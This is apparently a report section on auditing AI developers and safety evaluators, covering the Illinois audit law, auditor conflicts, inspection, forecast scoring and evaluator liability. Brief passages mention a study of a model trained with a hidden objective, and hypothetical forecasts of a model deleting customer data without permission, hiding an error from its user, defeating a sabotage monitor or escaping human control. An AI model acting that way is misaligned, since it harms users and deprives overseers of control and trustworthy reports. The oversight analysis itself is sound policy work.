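Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had surveyed its staff as promised, even if it thought the staff's answers were wrong.

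Illinois is also the only one of the three that regulates auditors' conflicts of interest. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The published report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts they have, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The ban seems to apply to the audit firm, not to each member of its staff. If so, the evaluator whose husband owns $6.0 million of Anthropic shares could audit Anthropic as long as the report disclosed the conflict. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could. Donations from Anthropic employees probably wouldn't disqualify Transluce, because the money didn't come from the company. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether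 Accenture's business of helping clients use Claude would count.

The fines apply to developers, not auditors. Illinois could presumably fine a developer that hired an auditor with a forbidden interest, but the law sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. For a developer worth $1.6 trillion, a $1 million fine is less than 0.0001% of its value. Bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit would probably deter it more.

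Federal officials are moving faster than Illinois but with less legal force. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards exist. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this kind of self-regulation could weaken outside verification, because companies can seek out a lenient evaluator.

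### How financial auditors answer for their work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of audits and read the working papers. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still have been right, because an auditor can reach the right answer without doing enough work. An inspection can catch insufficient work before an error hurts anyone.

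Inspections work less well if firms know in advance which audits will be checked, because they can fix those first. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly over its use of stolen information about which audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Former board employees who had joined KPMG helped it get the lists. A body that inspected AI evaluators would need rules about its staff leaving to work for those evaluators.

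The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, which ends its work for listed companies. Revocation is a blunt penalty for a big firm. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left companies with only four large audit firms to choose from, and the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later. Few organisations can test AI models for sabotage, so a regulator would be even more reluctant to close one. It could more easily carry out a threat to suspend the person responsible or to bar the organisation from one type of assessment.

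Investors can also sue auditors. If the audited accounts in a public offering contain a serious misstatement, the auditor generally has to show that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. In other cases, investors usually have to prove that the auditor acted deliberately or recklessly. American courts have long worried about making auditors pay everyone who relied on them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the court let a lender sue accountants for fraud but not for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that negligence claims could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

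Some of these measures depend on settled professional standards. An inspector can tell whether an auditor counted the stock in a warehouse properly, because auditors agree on how to do it. The Illinois law requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but none exist yet for many questions about a model's intentions.

| Measure | What it needs | Could it work for AI now? |
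|---|---|---|
| Enforcing conflict rules | A list of forbidden ties | Yes |
| Punishing concealment | A full record of results | Yes |
| Inspecting whether a team followed its plan | A plan written before testing | Yes |
| Inspecting whether the tests were good enough | Agreed methods | For some abilities |
| Suing for negligence | An agreed standard of care | Only in clear cases |

### Keeping a record and checking it

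PCAOB rules require an auditor's papers to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work and the reasons for it. A safety assessor could meet a similar standard by writing down which tests she planned to run, logging every run, and giving her estimate of the risk, with her reasons, before she learned what her managers thought. A reviewer could then see from the log if she had repeated tests with alarming results but never those with reassuring ones. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want evaluators to record a plan before testing, justify any changes, and report planned tests separately from later exploration.

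The record should also include dissent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets staff who disagree with a decision file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. An AI company could attach dissents to its Risk Reports and send both to the board. If three of sixteen people thought a model was over a threshold, the directors could read what those three wrote rather than a colleague's summary of a follow-up conversation.

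A second team could repeat a sample of assessments, as technical staff did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If it randomly re-checked 20% of them, an assessor who wrote five biased reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵). Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeat work from a protected reserve that neither the companies nor the first evaluator could block. Adan and colleagues say evaluators can repeat tests only if they have access to the model, enough computing power, and lasting funding. A second team that had to ask the developer for all of this might not get it until after the developer had withdrawn the model.

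When no measurement can settle a disagreement between two teams, one solution is to test assessors on models with a known flaw. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea from forensic laboratories, where organisers can slip simulated cases into routine work without analysts knowing which ones are tests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic similarly trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, without seeing its training data or internal workings, so its failure could reflect its limited access as much as its skill.

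A developer or regulator could run tests like this every year and compare assessors who own shares with those who don't. However, an artificial flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and people who know they are taking a test may try harder than usual.

Companies can also publish their own errors. In its 2024 list, Anthropic admitted that, besides the late evaluations, some tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin its policy described. The company itself judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, so outsiders would still want to check that judgment. But others can't learn much from errors a company hides. American aviation regulators encourage openness by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation. The same approach would suit AI assessors who report their own honest mistakes, as long as it didn't protect people who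 concealed results.

### Scoring two assessors' forecasts

If assessors give probabilities, others can later score them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

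Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, forecast five events for the six months after a launch.

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Ana's squared error | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get around a safeguard | Yes | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| The model deletes a customer's data without permission | Yes | 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| A monitor misses planted sabotage | No | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
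| The model hides an error from its user in an audit | No | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Someone steals the model | No | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | **42%** | **18%** | **0.10** | **0.21** |

Ben was closer on two events and tied on another, but he scored worse because he gave low probabilities to both events that happened. The score doesn't show the direction of his errors, but his average forecast was 18%, while 40% of the events happened. This hints at a bias towards judging things safe, but it is weak evidence. If all of Ben's probabilities had been right and the events independent, there would still have been about a 21% chance of two or more happening.

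Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose Ana believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to please her manager, it rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. But the score can't correct her belief if owning shares in the company has already changed it.

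Warnings can also distort an evaluator's score. If an evaluator says that a safeguard will probably fail and the company then fixes it, the failure never happens and the evaluator looks too pessimistic. Evaluators should therefore forecast what will happen if the company makes no changes, and scorers should exclude the forecast if the company makes them.

Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to score. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% per model. Ana says 1% and Ben says 0.1%. Each time a model causes no disaster, Ben gets a slightly better score, though his estimate is ten times too low. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers average about two months between releases, so one company might release 50 models in a little over eight years. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and Ben would then still be ahead. The chance of at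 least one disaster would reach 95% only after about 300 models, or 50 years.

Scoring therefore has to rely mostly on smaller events. If Ben keeps underestimating the chance that safeguards fail, people have some reason to doubt his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But the link is uncertain, since someone could predict routine failures very well and have no idea whether a model would try to escape human control.

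### Licences for evaluators, and who can sue them

Several lawmakers want to license evaluators as independent verification organisations. In their November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues describe how a licensing body could work. It would grant licences for particular kinds of evaluation, so a team qualified to test AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to test models' cyberattack skills. It would review some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its licence.

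Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards. Both papers were written partly by people whose organisations might one day need these licences or benefit from limiting who gets one.

Kalkar and colleagues also survey laws and bills on evaluators. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for an official designation, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five organisations. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke a licence if the holder lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

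Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification. Under that rule, evaluators could still be sued for hiding a result but not for carelessly skipping a standard test.

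The case for such protection is that fear of lawsuits could make evaluators too cautious or drive them out of the field. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million to assess a model, and there is a 0.1% chance that the evaluator clears the model and it then causes $10 billion of damage. If a court could make the evaluator pay for all the damage, the evaluator's expected liability would be $10 million, five times its fee. It might refuse the work or call every model dangerous, since a developer whose launch it needlessly delayed would find it harder to prove a loss than people harmed by a model it had cleared.

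Very large liability would also affect evaluators unequally. An evaluator with $50 million in assets that owed $10 billion could lose only the $50 million, so its expected loss is about $50,000. A consulting firm as big as Accenture might have to pay most of the $10 billion. Unlimited liability could therefore drive away the firms best able to compensate victims and leave those that couldn't.

Capping the evaluator's liability at ten times its fee would help, because its expected loss would then be $20,000 and it could probably buy insurance. The insurer would have its own reason to ask how carefully the evaluator worked, though it would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

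Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators who act in good faith and follow established best practices, while making sure victims can still sue someone. This approach keeps some penalty for negligence, which the federal draft removes. But the protection depends on best practices that don't yet exist for the hardest assessments, so evaluators couldn't be sure in advance that they were protected.

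Lawmakers could start with duties that courts already know how to judge. An evaluator that hid an alarming result, lied about a conflict of interest or claimed to have run a test it had skipped would be liable for the harm, up to the cap. For now, the licensing body would handle disputes about whether an evaluator chose the right test, and the worst penalty would be losing the licence. Courts could take on more of those cases as evaluators come to agree on what a competent assessment includes.
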